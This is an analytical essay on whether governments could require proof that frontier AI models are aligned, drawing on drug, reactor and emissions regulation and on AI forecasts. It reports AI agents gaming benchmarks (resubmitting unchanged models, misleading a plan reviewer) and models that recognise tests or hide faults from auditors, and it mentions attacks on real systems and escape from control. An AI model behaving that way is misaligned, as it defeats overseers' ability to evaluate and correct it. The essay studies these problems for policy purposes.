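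Anthropic used two interpretability tools to investigate Mythos 5. One describes the model's internal activity in plain English, but its descriptions are sometimes false. The other measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word, so it gives only one-word clues. Together they gave weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Such tools can now support other evidence, but the researchers still put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, despite finding problems with both.

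### Auditing models with planted faults

Developers can test their auditors by planting a fault in a model and asking them to find it. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then gave it to four teams without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the fault. The fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. This is good evidence that outside auditors need more than conversations with a model. But the successful teams could search the training data, which included documents written to teach the fault. A fault that arose by accident might not leave such evidence in the data.

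The value of a clean audit depends on how often the auditors would catch a real fault. Suppose that, before the audit, there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault.

| Chance that the audit would catch the fault | Chance that a fault remains after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

If auditors find nine out of ten planted faults, the first row applies only if accidental faults are just as easy to find, and nobody knows whether they are.

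A deliberately bad model can also show that a test works. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its production models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs, which shows that the simulation can elicit the attack. The production models' results are therefore informative, though only about that kind of attack.

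### Formal guarantees

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those that evaluators never thought to try. The proofs about prototype collision-avoidance networks are an example, but aircraft that followed the networks' instructions could still collide. Stanovsky and colleagues note that proving even that a language model will always begin a sentence with a capital letter is NP-complete, and they conclude that proofs about large models are intractable. NP-completeness alone does not establish this, because it describes the hardest cases, and the collision-avoidance proofs also dealt with an NP-complete problem. The size of large models is a more practical barrier.

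Supporters of formal guarantees, including the researchers behind Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, propose a way around this. For example, an untrusted AI system could suggest a plan for running a power grid, together with a proof that the plan keeps every line below its maximum load. A small, simple program would check the proof, so the engineers would not need to know what the AI system was trying to do. The guarantee would be only as good as the mathematical description of the grid, which might not account for sabotage or storms.

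Mathematical proof could work for tasks with clear limits, but not for a general assistant, because nobody can write down in mathematics everything its users intend. A regulator could still usefully approve a system for the narrow tasks that proofs cover, though those proofs would not show that the system was aligned.

### Making safety claims reproducible

Outsiders often cannot check the evidence that developers already have. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the largest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. A researcher can usually rerun an ordinary image-recognition test, but when a company reports that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous help with biological weapons, it rarely publishes the test procedure or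 the reason for its threshold. AI companies averaged 40 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores them on disclosure. According to the index, no major developer had adequately disclosed how much its tests overlapped with its training data.

The proposal, from May 2026, would apply to papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers would list each paper's safety claims and the materials needed to check them, and would normally publish those materials. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors could examine them instead. If even that were impossible, researchers could mention the claim as background but not use it to argue that a model was safe to release.

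Tying the strength of a claim to what others can check is sensible, and a regulator could adopt this principle without waiting for new science. Confidential review would also help keep test questions out of training data. But the conference can enforce its rules only on papers submitted to it, and companies make many of their most important claims in system cards. Reproducibility also doesn't make a test valid. If the model recognizes the test, a second laboratory could rerun it and get the same misleading result.

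### Ten failures that AI researchers reduced

The most hopeful recent evidence is about fixing alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to work on, including deception, flattery, privacy violations and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and shared their results.

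The agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once without significantly reducing the model's general abilities. The experimenters then tested the best methods in ways the agents had not optimized for. The agents reduced all ten failures. Their methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations of one, three and five turns, the methods improved behaviour in almost every case. Optimizing for a single benchmark did not produce results that generalized.

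For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. If the original model had been honest in 60% of cases, the agents would have raised that to 94% and the human researchers to 68%. The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers could not revise their methods after seeing results. The agents' performance is still impressive, especially since they cost about $4 an hour.

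In a further trial, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and with only 2,400 training examples, this early version scored 65% on automated alignment audits, compared with 72% for the released model. Less capable AI systems may therefore be able to help align their successors. However, the agents had optimized for those same audits, so the result is weaker evidence about other behaviour. The earlier paper *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also used an AI agent to reduce flattery, political bias and some attempts to bypass safeguards.

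A monitor that read the agents' reasoning and actions caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 proposed methods. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it had imitated the benchmark in its training data or misled the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best came from a cheating attempt, but they acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

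These results support part of Tegmark's argument. If a regulator could specify a failure and a varied set of tests for it, companies could probably find fixes quickly and cheaply. Catalytic converters improved under similar conditions.

### Why fixing known failures is not enough

The agents started with a list of ten failures and a way to measure each one, but they had no way to look for other failures. Chen and colleagues name this as a limitation, because an agent has nothing to optimize when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark.

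Such a list can omit a failure, as happened with Mythos 5. The ten did not include its tendency to explain away evidence that a system is real. Anthropic had described milder forms of this biased reasoning in earlier models but had not tracked it closely. The company built a test for it only after Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, and then found that more varied alignment training reduced it. Researchers could measure the problem and work on it within weeks of recognizing it.

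Automating more of the research would not necessarily close this gap. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Such errors could lead researchers to deploy a misaligned model with confidence, whereas they would know if they had failed to find a solution. The danger is greatest for questions that have no agreed test, such as whether any serious fault remains.

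Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict new failures from how a system was built and what went wrong in earlier generations. Researchers could measure progress at finding unknown failures by checking the model's predictions against each new generation. But they would learn about the failures the model missed only after someone else had found them.

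## Why some requirements produced a science and others did not

A proof-of-safety rule for AI would at first require evidence that nobody can yet produce. Several earlier rules began in a similar position, but only some led to better methods. Six conditions might explain the difference: a workable method already existed, people could observe the property soon enough for the result to be useful, the regulator could judge the evidence and refuse approval, the market was worth the cost, failures were easy to see and trace, and the thing being tested did not adapt to the test.

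| Case | Method existed | Property observable in time | Regulator could refuse and judge | Market worth the cost | Failures visible and traceable | No adaptation to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug efficacy, from 1962 | Met: randomized trials dated from the 1940s | Met: trials took months or a few years | Partly met: the FDA could refuse but had to borrow experts | Met: one disputed product line earned $30 million a year | Partly met: birth defects were obvious, useless drugs were not | Met: a drug cannot recognize a trial |
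| Reactor risk, from 1954 | Partly met: fault trees arrived in the 1960s | Partly met: pumps fail often enough to count, cores do not | Partly met: officials could refuse licences but not judge probabilities | Met: owners paid to keep their plants open | Partly met: meltdowns are unmistakable but very rare | Met: a pump cannot recognize an inspection |
| Car exhaust, from 1970 | Met: a laboratory test and a rough catalytic converter | Met: one test drive gave a reading | Met: officials could bar sales and read the instruments | Met: carmakers needed the American market | Met: analysers measured each model | Partly met: some later cars detected the test |
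| Electric cars in California, from 1990 | Unmet: no battery was good enough | Met: range and exhaust were easy to measure | Partly met: officials could judge, but a court blocked the rule | Met: California was too large to abandon | Met: any driver would notice a short range | Met: a battery cannot recognize a test |
| Laboratory accidents, from 2014 | Partly met: event trees existed, error rates did not | Unmet: infections were rare and nobody counted mistakes | Partly met: officials could refuse money but set no limit on risk | Unmet: about 20 research groups with nothing to sell | Unmet: no comprehensive reporting system | Partly met: viruses do not react to scrutiny, but staff can hide mistakes |
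| Neural networks in aircraft, from 2019 | Partly met: methods exist for less critical uses | Partly met: minor failures are frequent enough to count, catastrophic ones are not | Met: agencies can refuse, and Europe's soon wrote guidance | Partly met: airliners already fly safely without them | Met: investigators examine crashes closely | Met: a runway detector has no concept of a test |
| Driverless cars, from about 2020 | Met: researchers already compared crash rates | Partly met: injuries took a few years, deaths take longer | Partly met: some states require permits, Washington does not | Met: companies want the taxi business | Met: companies must report crashes | Met: the evidence comes from ordinary driving |
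| AI alignment, in late 2026 | Unmet: tests find faults but cannot rule them out | Partly met: known faults appear in tests, hidden ones may not | Unmet: no US or EU approval power, and most experts work for developers | Met: leading models earn billions of dollars | Partly met: investigators traced this year's attacks, but deception can go unnoticed | Unmet: models recognize many tests |

### Reading across the cases

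Seven past cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions, and some of these marks are debatable. Comparing similar cases is more informative than counting marks. The two car rules applied to the same industry, but engineers were much closer to a clean exhaust than to a practical battery, and only the exhaust rule got results within about a decade.

Reactor engineers and biosafety analysts both had event trees but too little data. Risk assessment advanced for reactors because plant owners and the regulator paid for research. Hardly anyone paid for research on laboratory risks, so risk assessment stalled there.

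A method is not enough unless someone can require its use. Upjohn, for example, sold Panalba for 12 years without completing an adequate trial. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of the FDA. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a preliminary draft, he argues that much of the modern system for reviewing efficacy was in place before the thalidomide crisis, because officials had learned from reviewing drugs for safety since 1938. Junod's history gives the 1938 law less credit. If Carpenter is right, the 1962 amendments achieved less by themselves, but regulators can learn even from having a weak power to refuse approval.

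The exhaust rule also produced new methods, which the drug law mostly did not. Engineers could measure each improvement, which is probably the most important condition for funding to produce science. AI researchers can measure improvement on known faults, but not progress toward determining whether any serious fault remains.

Legislators can change only some of the entries in the AI row. They can give a regulator the power to refuse approval, pay for its experts and require developers to report incidents, but they cannot create a verification method by passing a law, or stop a model from recognizing a test.

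### What approval regulation needs

Drug regulators require companies to test their products and can refuse a licence based on the results. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation and explain why it leads to more evidence. The regulator usually wants more certainty than the company does, so the company runs more tests than it otherwise would. Drug companies also profit more from their newest products than from older ones, so even a rich company wants to keep the regulator's good opinion for its next application. AI developers also rely heavily on new models, which should give them a similar incentive.

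A regulator needs a stable thing to approve. A drug is the same molecule in every patient, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients. But a developer can change an AI model's behaviour with a little more training, and a customer can change its capabilities by connecting it to other software. Officials would have to decide which changes require a new application and whether evidence about one version applies to the next. Drug reviewers also start from the maker's claim about what the drug treats. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* notes that makers of general-purpose AI are much less likely to make claims specific enough to test.

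The regulator also has to know which companies to watch. This is fairly easy in AI, because training a leading model costs so much that few companies can do it. Carpenter and Ezell warn that more efficient training could increase the number of these companies, and that the companies deploying a model may lack the expertise and access to test it properly.

Measuring the risk is harder. Many drugs strain the liver, so doctors have studied liver damage for decades and can define it, detect it and estimate how often a drug causes it. They also know most of the other things that can go wrong. For frontier AI, experts may be unable to list the possible disasters, let alone estimate their probabilities. Tests based on imagined scenarios have a poor precedent in finance, where stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

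Regulators must also be able to see what companies do. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks report hundreds of figures every quarter. AI developers face no comparable oversight. Some could also train models secretly or in countries with weaker rules, although the largest training runs use so much computing power that its suppliers could detect them.

Carpenter and Ezell think the two most serious obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, though they regard neither as permanent. Evidence since 2024 that models recognize when they are being tested has made the second obstacle look worse. But Carpenter and Ezell's list describes a mature system, and American drug regulation lacked parts of it in both 1938 and 1962. Carpenter points out that it took medicine a century or more before doctors could count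 most harms from drugs. The list is therefore more useful as a guide to what governments should build than as a reason to wait until everything is in place. But a regulator of superintelligence might not be able to learn from mistakes as drug regulators did.

### Whether anyone could carry out the rule

The law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) applies two tests to proposed AI rules. A rule is technically feasible if engineers agree on a way to do what it requires. It is institutionally feasible if an agency has the staff, information and powers to administer it. The article also examines whether complying with a rule would reduce the harm that prompted it.

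Licensing general-purpose models does badly on the technical test. A crash test imitates common accidents, but when a general-purpose model finishes training, nobody knows all its uses. Developers also update models often, and a licence threshold based on computing power may miss small models that match larger ones. On the institutional test, the main problem is staffing, since fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go to work for government.

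New York City required employers to audit AI hiring tools for bias before there was a standard for those audits. It then delayed enforcement twice because so many people asked what an audit should include. The law quickly produced a written standard, but that standard was a proxy. The final rule of April 2023 relies on a ratio between the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75. Anyone can calculate this, but it does not show whether the tool picks good employees or whether a fairer tool would do the job as well.

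Two of Guha and colleagues' examples are more encouraging. The FDA had cleared 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, and it has begun to let makers get advance approval for some updates, so licensing AI is feasible when a product has a narrow job. Financial audits in the United States date from the mid-19th century, but accounting was not standardized until the 20th, when regulators made audits compulsory for public companies after the 1929 crash. The legal requirement produced a shared standard after decades of voluntary practice had failed to. But accountants could check a company's books against its invoices and bank balance.

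These examples suggest that the feasibility critique is strong against a single licence covering everything a model might do, but much weaker against a rule requiring evidence about a particular use or a known fault.

### Research that serves the proxy

Drug regulators accept proxies called surrogate endpoints. A cancer drug, for example, may win approval because it slows tumour growth, before anyone knows whether it extends lives. In some fields, most or all new drugs now reach the market this way. Carpenter thinks AI might have surrogates too, such as how easily an attacker can get a model to ignore its safeguards. This measure would capture a model's resistance to misuse better than its aims, and developers would start training for it as soon as approval depended on it.

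Even a fairly good test becomes weak if a developer can keep retaking it. Suppose a test catches a misaligned model 80% of the time. The developer retrains the model after each failure, but every new version is still misaligned, and the results are independent. The chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the regulator sees only the version that passed, it will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

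Guha and colleagues suggest that regulators could have developers register tests in advance, as drug companies register clinical trials, so that the regulator would know about any failures. The regulator could also require success on several different tests and keep some of them secret. These precautions would make a proxy harder to exploit, but would not establish that it measures the right thing. Drug researchers can eventually compare a proxy with patients' survival, while AI researchers can compare theirs with planted faults and past incidents, which may not resemble the fault that matters.

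### Standards that suit incumbents

Guha and colleagues report that Pymetrics, which sells AI hiring tools, released its own bias-detection software and then worked with a political strategy firm to lobby for New York's audit law. A company that already has a test can sincerely believe everyone should use one, but it also gains if the law requires what its test measures. In AI, the largest developers have most of the experts and the only full access to their models, so the first official standard would probably resemble what they already do.

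The cost of compliance could also protect established companies. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing may shield them from competition, and prefers standards that practitioners develop from experience. In one study of new drugs and biological treatments, the median cost of bringing a product to market was over $1.1 billion. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which is broadly sympathetic to the agency, concedes that regulatory hurdles have reduced competition among drug companies. It also objects that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies whose fees fund its reviews.

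A concentrated industry has one safety advantage, because a regulator can watch five developers more easily than 500. A government can limit incumbents' influence by owning the tests, paying its examiners from taxes and accepting any method that performs well on a common challenge, such as finding deception deliberately planted in a model. When nobody can measure which method is better, officials have little evidence to weigh against the incumbents' advice.

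### Work that moves and access that disappears

A strict rule might also drive away the developers it is supposed to motivate. They could move to countries with weaker rules, or foreign companies could take the lead. Guha and colleagues compare licensing with export controls on technology, which some companies have avoided by altering their products.

European countries long accepted cheaper experiments and thinner applications for new drugs than the United States did, but they eventually moved towards American standards rather than the reverse. Many observers now consider European drug regulation stricter. This is good evidence that a race to the bottom is not inevitable. It is less reassuring about AI, because one country's drug standards mostly affect its own patients, while a dangerous model built in one country could harm people in every country. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international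 agreement matters far more for AI than for drugs.

The threat to research may be easier to overlook. Much of what the public knows about large models comes from independent researchers and openly available models. If a licensing rule stopped developers from sharing unapproved models with anyone, the scientists most likely to find better tests would lose access to those models. Guha and colleagues would prefer regulators to recruit these researchers rather than burden them.

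Drug law offers a way around this, because the FDA gives unapproved drugs an investigational status so that researchers can study them under supervision. An AI regulator could likewise give qualified outsiders secure access to a model before approval, and make that access a condition of applying. Some risk of theft would remain, but without such access the developer would be the only source of evidence about its model.

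### The cost of waiting for approval

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes the strongest case that requiring approval would itself do harm. The essay responds to Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, who had said the administration might release advanced models only after they were "proven safe". Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency took about another decade to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths each year. Officials get blamed for approving a harmful drug, but nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for a good one, so the agency has reason to be too cautious.

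AI could make this worse, because delaying one model might postpone better diagnoses, stronger cybersecurity and new medicines all at once. The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years that drug development takes with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model typically stays current. It adds that approval would favour companies that can afford lawyers, and that requiring permission for software that produces speech might violate the First Amendment. It recommends that the government instead support voluntary testing, technical standards and rapid responses to specific threats.

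The comparison of years with months is misleading because the longer figure covers the whole period from a drug's discovery to its registration. According to Guha and colleagues, the median FDA review of a standard application took 10.1 months in 2018. The required trials add years, so the essay is right that regulation is slow. Even a ten-month review would last for most or all of a model's useful life. An AI regulator would have to work much faster than the FDA, probably by examining a model during training rather than after it.

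The AI Now Institute suggests that controlling a product's sale may be constitutionally safer than controlling its marketing, but it also lists the First Amendment among the unresolved problems.

The benefits of delay depend on what the regulator can learn from it. Let *p* be the amount by which testing lowers the chance of a catastrophe, *L* the loss the catastrophe would cause, and *B* the benefits that people forgo while they wait. The delay is worthwhile if

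*p* × *L* > *B*

The essay focuses on *B*, while advocates of approval focus on *L*. The state of the science determines *p*. If a regulator accepts a proxy that a misaligned model can pass, *p* is close to zero, and the public bears the delay without becoming much safer. The essay's argument is therefore strongest against a rule that becomes a routine test. If *L* is as large as Max Tegmark and David Krueger believe, the argument is weak against a refusal that keeps a dangerous system off the market.

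AI Now Institute also disputes the assumption that evidence would appear without the rule. Its introduction cites Amy Kapczynski, one of the project's advisers, who wrote that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. This is an exaggeration, since pharmacology existed before the FDA had its powers and developed partly without them. But Upjohn's conduct supports the narrower claim that companies may leave a profitable product untested if testing is not required. Voluntary testing is also least reliable when a bad result would cost the company the most.

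The AI Now Institute finds drug-style approval most practical for particular applications, such as a system that reads medical scans. It thinks approval may be unworkable for the general-purpose models underneath, whose harms nobody can list in advance. This is a problem for advocates of a proof-of-safety rule, because alignment is mostly a property of the underlying model.

### Designs that might help

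A regulator could introduce the requirement in stages. Developers might first have to register large models and report the tests they run, then provide evidence about specific faults, and later make a case for alignment as a whole. Carpenter argues that registration would show officials how much useful evidence a light rule yields and what each further requirement would cost. Guha and colleagues suggest regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision, and report that trials of these in finance helped regulators write better rules. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* gives a reason to start early, arguing that governments regulated nuclear power too strictly after accidents such as Chernobyl.

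Staging suits a problem whose science is unfinished, because each stage requires something developers can do. Each stage must also be strict enough to matter, as the interim exhaust limits were. Carpenter and Ezell concede that a severe disaster could happen while the rules are still light. A staged rule for AI would therefore need a separate limit on the most dangerous systems, kept in place until there was enough evidence to lift it.

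Conditional approval would let a developer release a model for limited uses while gathering more evidence. Drug regulators do this with follow-up studies, and the results are discouraging. Companies promised 85 such studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later. For drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, more than 70% of follow-up commitments were late by the end of 2020. The AI Now Institute observes that the FDA's influence over a company falls sharply once a product is on sale.

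An approval that expired automatically would preserve some of that influence, because the developer would lose revenue if it missed the deadline. This could work for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall every copy. A model like that would need stronger evidence before release.

A government could sensibly combine public funding with a mandate, because they solve different problems. A regulator's power to refuse approval gives companies a reason to want evidence, but they will mostly look for evidence that gets their own product approved. Grants can support researchers who have no product and are free to discover that a popular test does not work. Unlike the Orphan Drug Act's subsidy, which could rely on the FDA's existing test, public money for alignment would have to help create the test. Some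 of that money should also go to the regulator's examiners.

Publishing the reasons for each refusal would take comparatively little effort. The FDA's earlier rejection letters had each gone to a single company, but every drug company could learn from its public order against Panalba. An AI regulator could likewise publish its reasons when it found, for example, that a model had recognized the tests or that a developer had reported only the versions that passed. It would have to withhold the test questions, and sometimes details that would help an attacker, but rival developers would still learn which arguments had failed, and outside researchers would know which problem to work on next.

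## How long an evidentiary standard takes, set against forecasts of AI progress

Even a well-designed proof-of-safety rule needs time to work. In the earlier cases, officials took anywhere from almost no time to half a century to say what evidence they would accept. Some forecasters expect AI systems to be able to replace human AI researchers by the end of 2027.

### The lags in seven cases

The second column of this table shows how long each method for producing evidence, such as the laboratory test for car exhaust, had existed when the law began to require that evidence.

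| Case and start of the demand | Age of the method | Lag to a written standard | Lag to routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug efficacy, 1962 | 14 years | 7 to 8 years | About 15 years |
| Reactor risk, counted from the 1954 law | Not yet invented | 44 to 50 years | A little over 40 years |
| Reactor risk, counted from the 1972 study | About 10 years | 26 to 32 years | About 25 years |
| Car exhaust in the United States, 1970 | About 2 years | Almost none | Almost none |
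| Electric cars in California, 1990 | Already in use | Almost none | Almost none |
| Laboratory accidents, 2014 | About 40 years | More than 12 years, unfinished | More than 12 years, unfinished |
| Neural networks in aircraft, 2019 | Decades | 2 years for provisional guidance, more than 7 for the industry standard, unfinished | More than 7 years, unfinished |
| Driverless cars under UN rules, 2026 | Decades | Almost none, after 11 years of work | Not begun |

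The two car rules had the shortest lags because officials could already measure what they were regulating, although the laboratory exhaust test was only a proxy for emissions on the road. The lag was longer for biosafety, even though event trees were an old method, because analysts did not have the error rates to put into them.

The sample may make regulation look slower than it usually is. Historians and campaigners write about these cases because something dramatic happened, often a disaster or a court fight, while an agency that quietly adopted an existing test within a year would leave little to study. Rules that never led to any standard are also easy to overlook, and leaving them out makes regulation look faster. Three of the seven cases have not reached routine use, and averaging only the finished ones would omit waits that may turn out to be among the longest.

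The table shows that a lag of a decade or more is possible even when a good method exists, but it cannot give a probability for alignment. If alignment were a random eighth case from the same population, it would have a one-in-eight chance of taking the longest. But AI models can often tell when they are being tested, and nobody has an instrument that measures their aims, so alignment is probably one of the harder cases.

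### What forecasters expect

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system counts as an automated coder when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

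In November the group published an even shorter timeline for a harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this milestone a 50% chance before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the group's forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group published the update quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

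METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

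The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates a lot in both directions. It first built a scenario around automated coding in 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that an update in late December 2025 moved automated coding to the 2030s, about three years later. Within 11 months the group again expected the harder milestone in 2027.

These swings partly reflect how hard it is to choose what to extrapolate. The group's model used to rely on time horizons, which measure the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete by how long a person would need for them. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. They now prefer to estimate the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtract one, and extrapolate from how often the result doubles.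 A speed-up of 1.5 times would become 2 times after one doubling and 3 times after another. Small errors in measuring today's speed-up can move the forecast considerably. If the true starting figure were 1.25 instead of 1.5, every later milestone would arrive one doubling time later.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and said in the autumn that it was making strong progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The date is a target rather than a forecast. A company raising money has reasons to sound confident, but it also knows more about its own systems than outsiders do.

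Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks make AI look better at research than it is, because they favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. He compared forecasts with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. His evidence concerns real work, which an automated researcher would have to do, but it covers only five months and he had little comparable data from Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a survey of the revised forecasts, takes an intermediate position, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

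Broader groups of forecasters expect a longer wait. On 26 July 2026, the forecast dates on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that experts surveyed in April and May gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. The Institute's demanding definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

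The experts' median chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 was 80%. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050. Both groups made these forecasts before METR published its November findings.

### A mandate enacted in 2027

Suppose a government passes a proof-of-safety rule in 2027 and takes three, eight or 20 years to reach a usable standard. Three years is slightly longer than European aviation officials took to publish provisional guidance. Eight years is about how long drug trials took to get a valid written rule. Twenty years is between how long drug trials took to become routine and how long reactor risk assessment took after 1972.

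The table sets these lags against OpenAI's target, the Metaculus date for a general AI system, and the expert median for AGI.

| Lag | Standard ready | Systems arrive in 2028 | Systems arrive in 2032 | Systems arrive in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2030 | 2 years late | 2 years early | 20 years early |
| 8 years | 2035 | 7 years late | 3 years late | 15 years early |
| 20 years | 2047 | 19 years late | 15 years late | 3 years early |

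If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the standard would be a year later than the third column shows. The standard would come too late under the fast forecasts even with the shortest lag, and in time under the slow one even with the longest. Someone confident in either forecast can therefore judge the timing without knowing how long the science would take. The length of the lag matters most to people whose forecasts lie in between.

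These dates refer to different achievements, and the last column is probably too reassuring. An AI system could escape its developer's control without being better than most lawyers and accountants at their jobs, so governments would need evidence about its alignment well before it met the Institute's definition of AGI.

Capabilities also advance during the lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index, and the highest score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the score would rise by about 42 points over a three-year lag, roughly five times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At twice the rate, it would rise by about 84 points. Nobody knows whether either trend will last, but a test designed in 2027 could be applied to very different models by 2030.

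### The moving target

A standard that works on one generation of models may not work on the next. Drug regulators can reuse a trial design for decades because human biology hardly changes. AI models keep changing in ways that affect the tests, for example by getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

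The leading AI model now changes often. GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch AI's index for almost a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026. Epoch AI found that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Some of the lead changes were between models from the same company, and Epoch counted any increase in score, including some within the margin of error.

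Seventeen changes in that period is about seven a year. If an alignment test has a 90% chance of remaining valid at each change, the chance that it is still valid is 48% after one year (0.9⁷) and about 10% after three. If only one change in four is large enough to threaten the test, the three-year figure rises to 56%. Officials would not know which figure was closer to the truth, because a test that has stopped working can produce the same results as a valid test that every model passes.

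METR's work at Anthropic shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but might already have crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later. In the meantime, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models, according to dates in The Indian Express.

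As AI takes over more of the research, each new model may arrive sooner and be put to work on its successor sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that this leaves less time to verify each model before it helps build the next one. A regulator that examined only the released version could be judging a model that the developer had already replaced internally.

A standard would last longer if it specified how to validate a test instead of naming a particular one. The FDA's 1969 rules similarly described what made a study adequate, so companies could apply them to drugs developed later. An AI regulator could require developers to plant a fault in each new model and show that their test still finds it. This would catch some tests that had stopped working. But developers would have to repeat the work for every model, and they could still miss accidental faults.

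### What could shorten the lag

AI agents have already reduced known alignment failures within two days, and similar agents could help design and check tests. But the same automation also speeds up work on capabilities. Suppose that at today's pace dangerous systems are ten years away, and that a standard needs five years of research plus three years of public comment, lawsuits and argument. The standard would be ready two years before the systems. If AI makes all research five times as fast, the systems would arrive in two years. The standard would take four, because the research would shrink to one year but the other steps would still take three, so it would be two years late.

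Automation therefore helps only if it speeds up verification more than it speeds up capabilities. A government could encourage this by paying for computing power that researchers may use only for verification, or by requiring developers to reserve some of their own for it. Either approach is most likely to work on problems with a clear measure of success.

AI researchers can also run experiments much faster than drug companies. Upjohn expected a proper study of Panalba to take two years, while an AI laboratory can copy a model and run a test thousands of times overnight. This is a reason to expect a shorter lag than in medicine, at least for failures that researchers know how to provoke.

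Only a few companies train the most capable models, which should also help. A regulator could put examiners inside all of them and compare their results on the same test within weeks.

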